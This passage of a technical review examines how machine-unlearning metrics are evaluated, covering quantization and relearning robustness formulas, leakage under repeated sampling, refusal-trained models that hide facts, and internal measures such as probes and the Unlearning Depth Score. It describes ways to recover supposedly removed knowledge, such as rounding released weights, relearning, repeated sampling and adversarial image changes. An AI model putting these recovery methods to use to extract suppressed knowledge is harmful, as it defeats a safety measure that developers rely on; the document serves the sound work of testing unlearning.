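If the largest weight in the block is 0.8 and $N$ is 4, the step is 0.1. If unlearning then lowers a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, the two values round to 0.31875 and 0.2875, and the change survives.

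Unlearning tends to make small changes of this sort. MUSE's experiments use a peak learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, whereas Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at $3 \times 10^{-4}$, thirty times higher. Constraints on the retain set keep the weights even closer to their original values. Developers have good reason to use them, since gradient ascent on MUSE reduced the model's general performance by 18 percent with a constraint and nearly eliminated it without one. But rounding removes more of the difference between the unlearned model and the original when the two are closer.

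Later papers sometimes overstate the effect. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark that includes quantization among its three standard recovery tests, describes the original and unlearned models as becoming identical when quantized. That would be true only if no weight crossed a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries 0.1 apart, changing each weight by 0.03 moves about 30 percent of them across a boundary, so the two quantized models are similar but not identical.

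*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) makes a different mistake in claiming that moving a weight by half a step is enough to change its rounded value. This holds for a weight that starts on a multiple of the step, but with a step of 0.1, a weight can go from 0.26 to 0.34 and still round to 0.3. The paper's method doesn't depend on the exact figure. It concentrates the changes in a few layers that the forget set affects more strongly than the retain set does, so that each change is more likely to survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues had tried something similar, with higher learning rates and updates restricted to the most relevant parts of the model. This reduced the recovery, but the results were very sensitive to the settings. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) pursues the same goal by training small added matrices instead of the full weights.

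Rounding alone took the model from 13 percent to 89 percent, with no further training on Harry Potter text. The score computed at full precision did not predict this change.

### Testing metrics on 400 unlearned models

Dorna and colleagues used quantization and relearning to score each metric. They produced about 400 unlearned models on TOFU, using eight unlearning methods with many settings and the same small language model as for the pools.

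These models count only if they pass two filters. The first excludes any model whose general performance dropped by more than 20 percent, because nobody would deploy it. The second excludes any model that still has the knowledge according to the metric under test, using the threshold from the faithfulness experiment. The remaining models are usable and appear to have forgotten, which is the case a developer worries about. Since the second filter depends on the metric, each metric is tested on its own set of models. A metric that rarely indicates forgetting is tested on only a few, and forgetting may be easier to judge correctly in those.

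For the quantization test, Dorna and colleagues stored the weights in 4 bits. They used only models unlearned at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, the lowest in their experiments, because low rates leave the small changes that rounding is most likely to erase. A good metric should not rise. If $m$ is the score before quantization and $m'$ the score after it, the intended measure of robustness is

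$$Q = \min\!\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right).$$

A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore gives 0.25, and any fall gives the maximum of 1.

Relearning needs a different standard, since a model that trains on the forget set ought to learn from it. Dorna and colleagues gave each unlearned model one pass through the 400 question-answer pairs and did the same with a retain model, which was meeting these authors for the first time. With $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ as the resulting rises in the two models' scores, robustness is

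$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right).$$

If relearning raises the retain model's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, $R$ is 0.40. The extra 0.3 suggests that the unlearned model still had some of the knowledge before relearning, despite its low score.

The quantization result $Q$ and the relearning result $R$ are combined into one robustness score by their harmonic mean, $2QR/(Q+R)$, and a second harmonic mean combines that score with faithfulness. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers. The Truth Ratio, for example, scores 0.92 for quantization and 0.43 for relearning, so its robustness is 0.59, compared with 0.68 under an ordinary average.

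| Metric | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness | Overall, with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
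| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, MinK | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, MinK++ | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Extraction Strength ranks first again, in a test that also required it to separate models with and without the knowledge. The Truth Ratio, the most faithful metric, drops to third because unlearned models regain their scores on it much faster than the retain model acquires them. Three of the membership inference metrics are nearly as faithful as the Truth Ratio but do badly on both interventions. Dorna and colleagues advise against relying on them alone. They also note that quantization had already reversed the verdict of PrivLeak, MUSE's privacy score, in experiments by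 Zhang and colleagues. Paraphrased probability has the best relearning score in the table but the worst faithfulness.

The columns for quantization partly reflect how the formula treats small numbers. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gives a score of 0.50, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 gives 0.98. Raw probability can fall almost to zero after unlearning, while the Truth Ratio sits near 0.5 in a model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones. The same absolute change therefore lowers the score for probability far more. This may account for some of the gap between 0.60 and 0.92, but the published results aren't enough to tell how much.

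The formula also doesn't quite measure what Dorna and colleagues require, which is that a harmless change should not flip a verdict of forgetting. With a threshold of 0.35, a rise from 0.34 to 0.36 flips the verdict but scores 0.94, while a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 leaves the verdict unchanged but scores 0.50.

They tried probing as another intervention and then dropped it. They used the output layer of a retain model to decode the eleventh of the model's 16 layers. Every metric gave the probed models low scores, with no clear pattern. Eleven of the twelve metrics got a robustness of 0.99 or 1, and MinK++ got 0.83, so the test could hardly rank them. Unlike the probe in the earlier study, this one had not been trained on the forget set. That may be why it recovered so little, though the two studies also used different models and layers.

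### A ratio printed upside down

The formula for $Q$ given above is not the one that Dorna and colleagues print. In one published version of the paper, the text defines $m^a$ as the score before an intervention and $m^b$ as the score after it, and the quantization formula reads

$$q = \frac{m^b_{\text{unl}}}{m^a_{\text{unl}}}, \qquad Q = \min(q,\, 1).$$

Taken literally, this is the score after quantization divided by the score before, which would reward the failure the test is meant to catch. If a model's score rose from 0.1 to 0.4 because the knowledge had come back, $q$ would be 4 and the metric would get the maximum score. If the model's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the metric would get 0.25.

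The rest of the paper supports the opposite reading. Its graph captions describe models whose scores rise after quantization as evidence against the metric. A separate formula for probing makes sense only if $a$ stands for the score after the intervention, which suggests that the labels were switched at some point. The relearning formula fits either reading, because swapping the labels reverses the sign of both the numerator and the denominator and leaves the ratio unchanged.

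*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* restates the measure as $\min(m/m', 1)$, the score before divided by the score after. This matches the explanation in the original text, and the mistake in the printed equation is probably notational. But anyone who programs the test from that equation would rank metrics by the wrong behaviour, so it matters which version the software uses.

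### Penalising falls as well as rises

Even with the ratio the right way up, a metric loses nothing when its scores fall. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* objects to this. Quantization reduces a model's precision and can make its writing worse, and ROUGE then falls because the sentences no longer resemble the reference, whatever the model knows. The original formula counts that fall as perfect stability. The paper proposes symmetric versions:

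$$Q_{\text{sym}} = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R_{\text{sym}} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}.$$

Both equal 1 when nothing differs from what the test expects, and both go down with a departure in either direction.

| Case | Original formula | Symmetric formula |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization raises the score from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
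| Quantization lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Relearning adds 0.2 to the retain model, 0.5 to the unlearned model | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Relearning adds 0.2 to the retain model, 0.05 to the unlearned model | 1 | 0.40 |

The new formulas work as intended for falling scores, but they also penalize a metric less than before when scores rise. Rising scores indicate returning knowledge, which the test was created to detect.

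Symmetry is harder to justify for relearning. An unlearned model that learns the forget set more slowly than the retain model differs from a model that never saw the data, so it fails the strictest definition of unlearning. But slow relearning is not a sign of hidden knowledge. The unlearning method may have damaged the model or made it resistant to this particular training. In the last row of the table, the metric loses 0.60 even though the experiment gives no reason to doubt its verdict of forgetting.

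The paper applied its formulas to the same twelve metrics, using 150 unlearned models produced by the same eight methods. The next table compares the results with those of Dorna and colleagues.

| Metric | Robustness, original formulas | Robustness, symmetric formulas | Symmetric: quantization | Symmetric: relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
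| Exact Memorization | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Probability | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.59 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Membership inference, MinK | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
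| Membership inference, MinK++ | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

Extraction Strength remains the best of the twelve once faithfulness counts as well. Some of the others change places dramatically. ROUGE and the Truth Ratio fall below all four membership inference metrics, which had been at the bottom. (The paper's own activation-based metric does better than all twelve, with a robustness of 0.93.)

The new formulas can't explain the largest of these shifts. For a score that rises under quantization, the symmetric value is $2Q/(1+Q)$, where $Q$ is the original value. If both papers average over models, an original average of 0.48, as for the LOSS metric, could become at most 0.65 on the same models, but the reported figure is 0.94. The most likely reason is that the newer paper doesn't limit the quantization test to models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, which make up a third of its 150.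 Rounding affects models with larger weight changes less, so the test becomes easier overall.

The drop in ROUGE's score under relearning, from 0.48 to 0.20, has the same complication. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* attributes it to unlearned models recovering far more than the retain model learns in one pass. But the symmetric formula penalizes fast recovery less than the original does. If the paper's explanation is right, ROUGE's score should have risen on an unchanged set of models, so the drop must come from differences between the two sets of models.

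Results for models that handle images as well as text differ even more. *Open-MMUnlearning* ran quantization and relearning tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, came first overall with 0.95, and ROUGE-L came second with 0.92. Under relearning, ROUGE-L scored 0.96 and the Truth Ratio 0.99, although both had done badly on TOFU. MinK++ came last again. A metric's robustness score therefore depends on the models, dataset and unlearning methods used to test it, and it would be unwise to quote the score without them.

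### When the metric is not at fault

All these tests count it as a fault in the metric when its score moves more than the formula allows. But sometimes the score moves because the model has changed, and the metric should reflect that change.

Quantization can damage what a model knows as well as how it writes. If rounding destroys part of a model's knowledge of Solberg, the score should fall, but the symmetric formula penalizes the fall. The original formula does not penalize a fall, even when garbled sentences cause it. Neither formula can distinguish lost knowledge from worse writing because the quantization test, unlike the relearning test, compares the unlearned model only with itself. Quantizing the retain model too would help. It has no knowledge of Solberg to lose, so a fall in its ROUGE score would show how much of the change is due to worse writing.

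The relearning test uses the retain model, but it compares gains and ignores where each model starts. Suppose unlearning has reduced a model to answering "I do not know", with a ROUGE score of 0.05. One pass of relearning gets it to write ordinary sentences again, which raises its score to 0.40, about what a model can score on TOFU with stock phrasing alone. The retain model goes from 0.40 to 0.45. The original formula gives $0.05/0.35$, or 0.14, which looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge. But the relearned model still scores below the retain model and may not have a single fact right. The low ratio is partly a result of using ROUGE, and it does not show that the unlearning method left the facts in place.

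Wang and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell whether a shift in scores comes from the metric or the unlearning method, and they average over models and methods, hoping that the methods' effects cancel out. Averaging works only if the methods fail in different ways. If most of them merely suppress answers, nearly every metric based on answers will look fragile. If they all removed the knowledge completely, a poor metric could look as robust as a good one, because an intervention would have nothing to bring back.

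Whether a low score is good evidence of forgetting also depends on the goal. Rounding the weights took one model, discussed above, from 13 percent to 89 percent. A company that offers this model only at full precision, and wants only to stop it from reciting Harry Potter, could reasonably say that the 13 percent score is correct for its product. A company that publishes the weights could not, because anyone can round them. Nor could a company that claims to have removed the novels' influence, because rounding added no text, so the recovered knowledge must have come from the weights.

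The hardest problem is that each test uses the metric to check itself. To judge whether knowledge has returned after quantization, the test relies on a second score from the same metric whose first score is in doubt. A metric that fails to detect the knowledge both times gets a perfect score. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions had a robustness of 0.99 but a faithfulness of only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Scores that barely depend on whether knowledge is present are unlikely to change much when it comes back. Combining robustness with faithfulness only partly solves this problem, because the pools contain no models with suppressed knowledge.

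A more direct approach would be to quantize or retrain every unlearned model and report its score afterward instead of its original score. Dorna and colleagues reject this for everyday use because it requires access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have, and because relearning requires further training. They would keep such stress tests for a final audit before deployment, and use the results to find metrics that take less computation and don't require the tests.

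## Can a metric detect knowledge that a model does not express?

The models in the positive pool are an easy test for a metric because they were last trained to state the facts about the 20 fictitious authors, whereas an unlearned model was last trained not to state them. A harder test needs models that still have the facts but don't express them.

A metric that uses only a model's outputs can be unable to detect knowledge that the model does not express. Suppose one model was never trained on any text about Mira Solberg. Another encodes her birthplace in its middle layers, but its final layers have been trained to make it respond to every prompt exactly as the first model does. Any score computed from outputs will be the same for both. Unlearning methods rarely hide knowledge that well, so in practice it matters which metrics fail to detect each form of concealment. Dorna and colleagues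 expect testbeds to need new adversarial models as metrics improve.

### Models trained to answer "I don't know"

The simplest way to make a model hide a fact is to train it to refuse. TOFU's "I don't know" baseline, also called IdkNLL, does this, and the model's answers then have almost no ROUGE overlap with the correct ones.

Refusal training is harder to mistake for forgetting when a metric supplies part of the correct answer. Exact Memorization gives the model "Mira Solberg was born in the port town of" and checks which token it predicts next. Training on refusals mainly changes how the model begins an answer, so once the opening is supplied, the model may well continue with "Tolvik". When Dorna and colleagues compared unlearning methods, they combined Extraction Strength, Exact Memorization, the Truth Ratio and paraphrased probability into one score, where higher values mean more forgetting.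 IdkNLL scored 0.08, close to the original model's 0.00 and far from the retain model's 0.31, so the combined score detected that the knowledge was still there.

A related method, IdkDPO, trains the model to prefer the refusal to the original answer, which also makes the original answer less probable. It scored 0.56. By these four metrics, the model knows less about the authors than the retain model, which never read about them. A result beyond the retain model's suggests that the method has made the correct answers less probable, but it is little evidence of what the parameters still encode.

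### When only the most likely answer is clean

Benchmarks mostly use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its top-ranked token. Deployed chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose an unlearned model has to finish the sentence about Solberg's birthplace and gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.50 and the correct answer, "Tolvik", 0.45. Greedy decoding never produces "Tolvik", and Extraction Strength is 0 because it depends on which token ranks first. But if tokens are drawn at random, a user who asks a few times will probably see the correct answer.

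Much smaller probabilities also matter if someone can repeat the question. If each sampled answer leaks the fact with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ samples is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

If a model leaks information in 1 percent of its answers, a single answer will almost always contain no leak, but the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent.

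The calculation applies to one question at a time. An average leak rate of 1 percent over a forget set could also mean that one question in a hundred leaks every time and the rest never do. Repeating a question would then reveal nothing new, so an evaluator needs the rate for each question.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, turned repeated sampling into a test with a statistical guarantee. They sample $n$ answers to a question, count the leaks, and compute an upper confidence bound on the probability that the next answer will leak. If none of the answers leaks, the bound at confidence level $1 - \alpha$ is

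$$1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, a hundred answers without a leak rule out only leak rates above about 3 percent. It takes 299 such answers to bring the bound below 1 percent.

They tried this on a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had made to unlearn Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to retain nothing. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. The true rates may be lower, and there is no retain model for measuring how often a model would produce the keywords by guessing. On TOFU, the average ROUGE score of the sampled answers matched the greedy score for two gradient-based methods, but individual answers varied widely, so an average can also miss leaks.

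Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, object that measuring leakage per answer doesn't show how the risk grows with repeated attempts. Their metric is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. If $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right].$$

To estimate it, they sample $n = 200$ answers per question and average over every possible selection of $k$ answers from the 200, which gives a less noisy result than drawing $k$ answers once. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the $n$ answers leak, the estimate is

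$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, if one of four answers contains a leak and $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs leave out that answer, so the estimate is 0.5.

The next table gives their results on TOFU. An answer scores 1 if a separate language model judges that it implies the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.886 |
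| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.764 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but the score of the retain model, which has nothing to leak, also rises from 0.169 to 0.622. The answer to many TOFU questions is a genre, a parent's profession or a yes or no, so 128 guesses will often include the right one. A retain model also answered a question about MUSE's news articles correctly. When asked which number would replace the Polish bus route 666 to Hel, it gave the right answer, 669, in one of 64 samples, presumably by guessing a number close to the old one.

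The useful measure is therefore how far a score exceeds the retain model's. NPO's score is about 31 percent of the way from the retain model's to the original model's with one sample, and 47 percent with 128 samples. Sampling more does expose additional knowledge, but much less than a rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests.

The same comparison casts doubt on RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues designed to lower this metric. RULE repeatedly samples from the model, adds the leaking answers to the forget set and trains against them. A model that knew nothing would score far higher by chance than RULE's 0.041, which Reisizadeh and colleagues present as almost no leakage. RULE must therefore be steering the model away from correct answers. This over-unlearning could let someone work out the answers by elimination.

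Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty in the table as a remedy for sampling leaks. It makes the model's answers to forget-set questions nearly deterministic, so repeated sampling keeps producing the same text. This can stop a leak without removing any knowledge. In the later experiment, however, NPO leaked slightly more with the penalty than without it.

The results also depend on how the evaluator samples. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments, the setting that mattered most was top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. At a top-p of 0.2, drawing extra samples hardly increased leakage on TOFU. A company could reduce leaks by keeping top-p low on its own servers, but anyone with the model's weights can change it.

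Sampling reveals little about a model that has stopped answering properly. On WMDP's biology questions, a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26 percent accuracy no matter how many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time, and when it had to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish. These results don't show whether the hazardous knowledge is still in the model's parameters.

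### Changing only the last layer

An image classifier provides a cleaner example of hidden knowledge. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses them to choose a class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) applied standard unlearning methods to the last layer alone and left the earlier layers unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, they made a classifier forget one of the ten classes by training it on random labels for that class. When they changed only the last layer, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 94 percent to 0, and accuracy on the other nine stayed at 93.4 percent. When they changed the whole network, the figures were 0 and 92.9 percent. By these two measures, changing only the last layer works slightly better, although it leaves the model's features exactly as they were.

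Gao and colleagues explain how such a small change can have this effect. In a classifier trained to near-zero error, the features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. They prove that, if the features stay fixed, the optimal solution for a form of gradient ascent is to turn the forgotten class's weights to point the opposite way. The model then never chooses that class, but the features of the class's images remain as distinct as before. The proof assumes perfectly gathered features, but the experiments show the result roughly holds in real networks.

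Language models can behave similarly. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* cites an experiment by Hong and colleagues, who restored the original parameters in parts of unlearned language models. They found that unlearning by further training mostly changed how the final layers used stored information and left the information itself intact.

Models with a changed last layer could fill a gap in the testbed because the layers below the change still encode whatever they encoded before. An experimenter could take models from the positive pool, retrain only the last layer of each until the model stopped stating the facts, and check whether a metric still ranked these models above the negative pool. Metrics based on outputs would probably do much worse on this test than on the existing pools.

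### Four ways of looking inside

At each token, every layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next layer. Researchers have tried several ways to look for knowledge that the output doesn't show, using these states or the model's parameters.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict information the model does not express. Logit Lens needs no training. It feeds a hidden state from a middle layer directly into the original model's output layer to see which token it would produce. Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) measures whether two models place the same examples close together and the same examples far apart. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions on the forget set are to small changes in each parameter.

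*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* tested three of these on pools built like those of Dorna and colleagues. Logit Lens scored 0.927 for faithfulness, Fisher information 0.712, and CKA 0.648. According to the paper, CKA scored lowest because training can rearrange a model's hidden states without removing knowledge, so greater similarity to the retain model doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Fisher information reflects how training has shaped the parameters more than what knowledge they contain.

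### The Unlearning Depth Score, step by step

The same paper proposes the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which uses the original model to read the unlearned model's hidden states. The original model learned the forget set, so its later layers can decode states that contain the facts. If the original model can still produce the answer from an unlearned model's state, that state must contain relevant information. A score of 1 means the knowledge is erased and 0 means it is intact, the reverse of most metrics discussed so far.

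The calculation uses only the words that state the fact being tested. In the answer "Mira Solberg was born in the port town of Tolvik", the only such word is "Tolvik", because a model can predict the rest from the question.

1. Run the original model on the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability of "Tolvik" (averaged over tokens if there are several).
2. Run the retain model on the same text. At one layer, copy its hidden state at the position where the model predicts "Tolvik" into the original model, and let the original model's remaining layers finish the computation. The log-probability usually drops, because the retain model's state lacks the fact. Call the drop at layer $l$ $D^{\text{ret}}_l$.
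3. Repeat this for every layer, and keep only the layers where the drop is greater than 0.05. These are the layers at which the original model has something that the retain model lacks.
4. Copy in the unlearned model's hidden states instead, and call the resulting drop $D^{\text{unl}}_l$.
5. Calculate each layer's erasure ratio, which is the unlearned model's drop as a share of the retain model's, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

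$$e_l = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{D^{\text{unl}}_l}{D^{\text{ret}}_l},\, 0,\, 1\right).$$

6. Average the ratios, giving more weight to layers where the retain model's drop is larger:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l D^{\text{ret}}_l\, e_l}{\sum_l D^{\text{ret}}_l}.$$

Suppose only two layers pass the threshold. The retain model's states cause drops of 0.5 and 1.5, and the unlearned model's states cause drops of 0.1 and 0.6, so the erasure ratios are 0.2 and 0.4. The weighted average is $(0.5 \times 0.2 + 1.5 \times 0.4)/2 = 0.35$, which means about two thirds of the difference between the original model and the retain model remains. A model's score is the average over all questions.

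This method differs from simply looking for traces because step 2 uses the retain model as a baseline. A hidden state can help predict "Tolvik" just because it encodes that the sentence needs a place name. The retain model's state encodes that too, so the score counts only how much a hidden state helps beyond what the retain model's state provides.

### How well the score is supported

One check in the paper used models that had never seen a known share of the forget set, and scored each as if it had been unlearned. With a 1-billion-parameter model, UDS was 0.15 when 10 percent of the forget set was unseen, 0.50 when half was unseen, and 1.00 when all of it was unseen. The pattern held at 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, although the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with 10 percent unseen (0.10) and with half unseen (0.46).

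The score of 1.00 is guaranteed, because the model that had seen none of the forget set is also the retain model that sets the scale. The values between the extremes do show that the score tracks how many facts are missing. But each of these models had trained on some authors and never on others, so the results don't test whether the score correctly grades a single fact that a model has partly lost or partly hidden.

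UDS also separated the positive and negative pools better than any other metric, with a faithfulness of 0.971, followed by the Truth Ratio at 0.947. Over 900 pairs of models, these scores correspond to about 26 and 48 wrong comparisons, respectively. The pools can't show whether UDS finds hidden knowledge, so the paper relies mainly on case studies for that.

In one of them, an IdkDPO model had to predict that an author's genre was "historical fiction". Logit Lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, which looks like forgetting, while UDS gave 0.21. The table shows some of the layers.

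| Layer | Logit Lens drop, retain model | Logit Lens drop, unlearned model | Ratio | UDS drop, retain model | UDS drop, unlearned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.00 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1.00 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.00 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

At layers 11 and 13, Logit Lens makes the unlearned model appear to know less than the retain model. More likely, unlearning has shifted the hidden states into a form that the output layer can't decode directly. UDS first passes the shifted states through the original model's remaining layers, which recover most of the answer. At the last layer, where both methods use the output layer alone, both show that only a quarter of the difference has gone, which supports this explanation.

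Another case study, of an IdkNLL model, found that the depth of erasure varied with the type of question. It averaged 0.62 for the 21 yes-or-no questions, but below 0.05 each for names, book titles and other facts. The paper suggests that "I don't know" works as a kind of negation of "yes", and so changes deeper layers.

A simpler explanation may be that the 0.62 partly reflects where the fact appears in the answer. In a yes-or-no answer, the fact is the first word, so UDS reads the hidden state exactly where the model has learned to start its refusal. For a birthplace, it reads the state after the opening words of the correct answer, where the refusal training has little effect. If this explanation is right, the model may have lost no more of its yes-or-no facts than of the others.

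Limiting UDS to the range from 0 to 1 also hides over-unlearning. If the unlearned model's states cause twice the drop that the retain model's do, the score is still 1. In the paper, UNDIAL, a method that retrains a model on its own predictions with the correct tokens made less likely, had a UDS of 0.87. That is above the threshold of 0.77 that best separates the pools, so the knowledge counts as erased. But its combined membership inference score, on which 1 means behaving like the retain model, was only 0.09. The model may still carry traces of the forget set that UDS misses, or unlearning may have pushed it past the retain model, and UDS can't distinguish between these cases.

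The metric also requires someone to mark the words that carry the fact. The paper used the language model GPT-5.2 for this, and it is unclear how to do it for a long explanation or a chain of reasoning. The metric's meta-evaluation covers only TOFU. A retain model is needed to set the scale, but not to rank unlearned models. Averaging the drops from the unlearned model alone ranked 150 models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994). A developer can use that ranking to choose between methods, but not to determine whether the best one has removed the knowledge.

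### Does decodable mean usable?

One objection to all these internal metrics is that a model may not be able to use the information an experimenter decodes from it. The objection is strongest against linear probes, because the experimenter trains the probe on correctly labelled examples from the forget set. The apparent leftover knowledge may then be something the probe learned from those examples, using the model's good general-purpose features.

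Gao and colleagues trained probes on the features of several classifiers and measured accuracy on the forgotten classes. SalUn, one of the methods they tested, trains on random labels but updates only the parameters that matter most for the forget set. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class forgotten | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
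|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retain model | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

The unlearned models' own accuracy on these classes was between 0 and 3.4 percent, so the probes recovered a great deal of accuracy. But a probe on the retain model's features also reached 77 percent accuracy on a class that model had never seen, and on CIFAR-100 the retain model's features did better than any other model's in the table. Features learned from 99 kinds of object are also useful for recognising the hundredth, so high probe accuracy alone is not evidence that unlearning failed. The gap between the unlearned model's probe accuracy and the retain model's is better evidence. When the model has to forget 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, probes are almost twice as accurate on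 the features left by each of the three methods as on the retain model's features.

Gao and colleagues treat probe accuracy below the retain model's as an improvement, and propose a method that aims for it. This makes sense if the goal is a model that cannot recognise a class at all, but it goes too far if the goal is to remove the influence of data, because a model trained without the data would still have the features the method tries to remove.

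Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, compared unlearned models' features directly with the retain model's instead of training a probe. They made classifiers forget 100 to 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K. When the classifiers had to forget 100 randomly chosen classes, the outputs of several unlearned models came close to the retain model's. But when measured by CKA, every unlearned model's features were closer to the original model's than to the retain model's, and the methods ranked differently than they did by output.

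They also point out that randomly chosen classes make a weak test, because the model can learn the same features from similar classes in the retain set. A model that forgets one breed of dog still learns about dogs from the others. They instead propose forgetting classes that resemble those in a later task. A model that has really forgotten them should do worse on that task.

CKA is less conclusive here than the uniform result suggests. An unlearned model starts from the original model's parameters, while a retain model is trained separately, so some of the unlearned model's similarity to the original may just reflect that starting point. Comparing the original with a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, would show how much. CKA also separated the pools on TOFU poorly, but it may be better at detecting the forgetting of 100 classes of photographs, which is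 a much bigger change than forgetting 20 authors.

Another approach tests, without a decoder, whether the unlearned model itself can still give the forgotten answer. *RUB* (Xuan and Li, 2025), a benchmark of 15 unlearning methods for image models, searches for tiny changes to an image that make a classifier name the forgotten class again. On CIFAR-10, one method's accuracy on that class rose from 0 to 98 percent with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A retain model stayed at 0 percent on all three datasets.

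This shows that altered images can still elicit the forgotten label from the unlearned model but not from the retain model. It is weaker evidence that the unlearned model still recognises the forgotten images, because similar changes can push an ordinary classifier towards almost any label it was trained on. A useful control would be to alter images of other classes in the same way and check whether the model assigns them to the forgotten class just as readily.

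The two sets of image experiments suggest that the objection has some merit. After SalUn on CIFAR-10, a probe in Gao and colleagues' experiment recovered the forgotten class with 93 percent accuracy. In Xuan and Li's experiment, altered images brought the model's own accuracy back to only 7 percent. The features still distinguished the class, but the model had largely lost the ability to name it. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, accuracy after SalUn returned to almost 100 percent.

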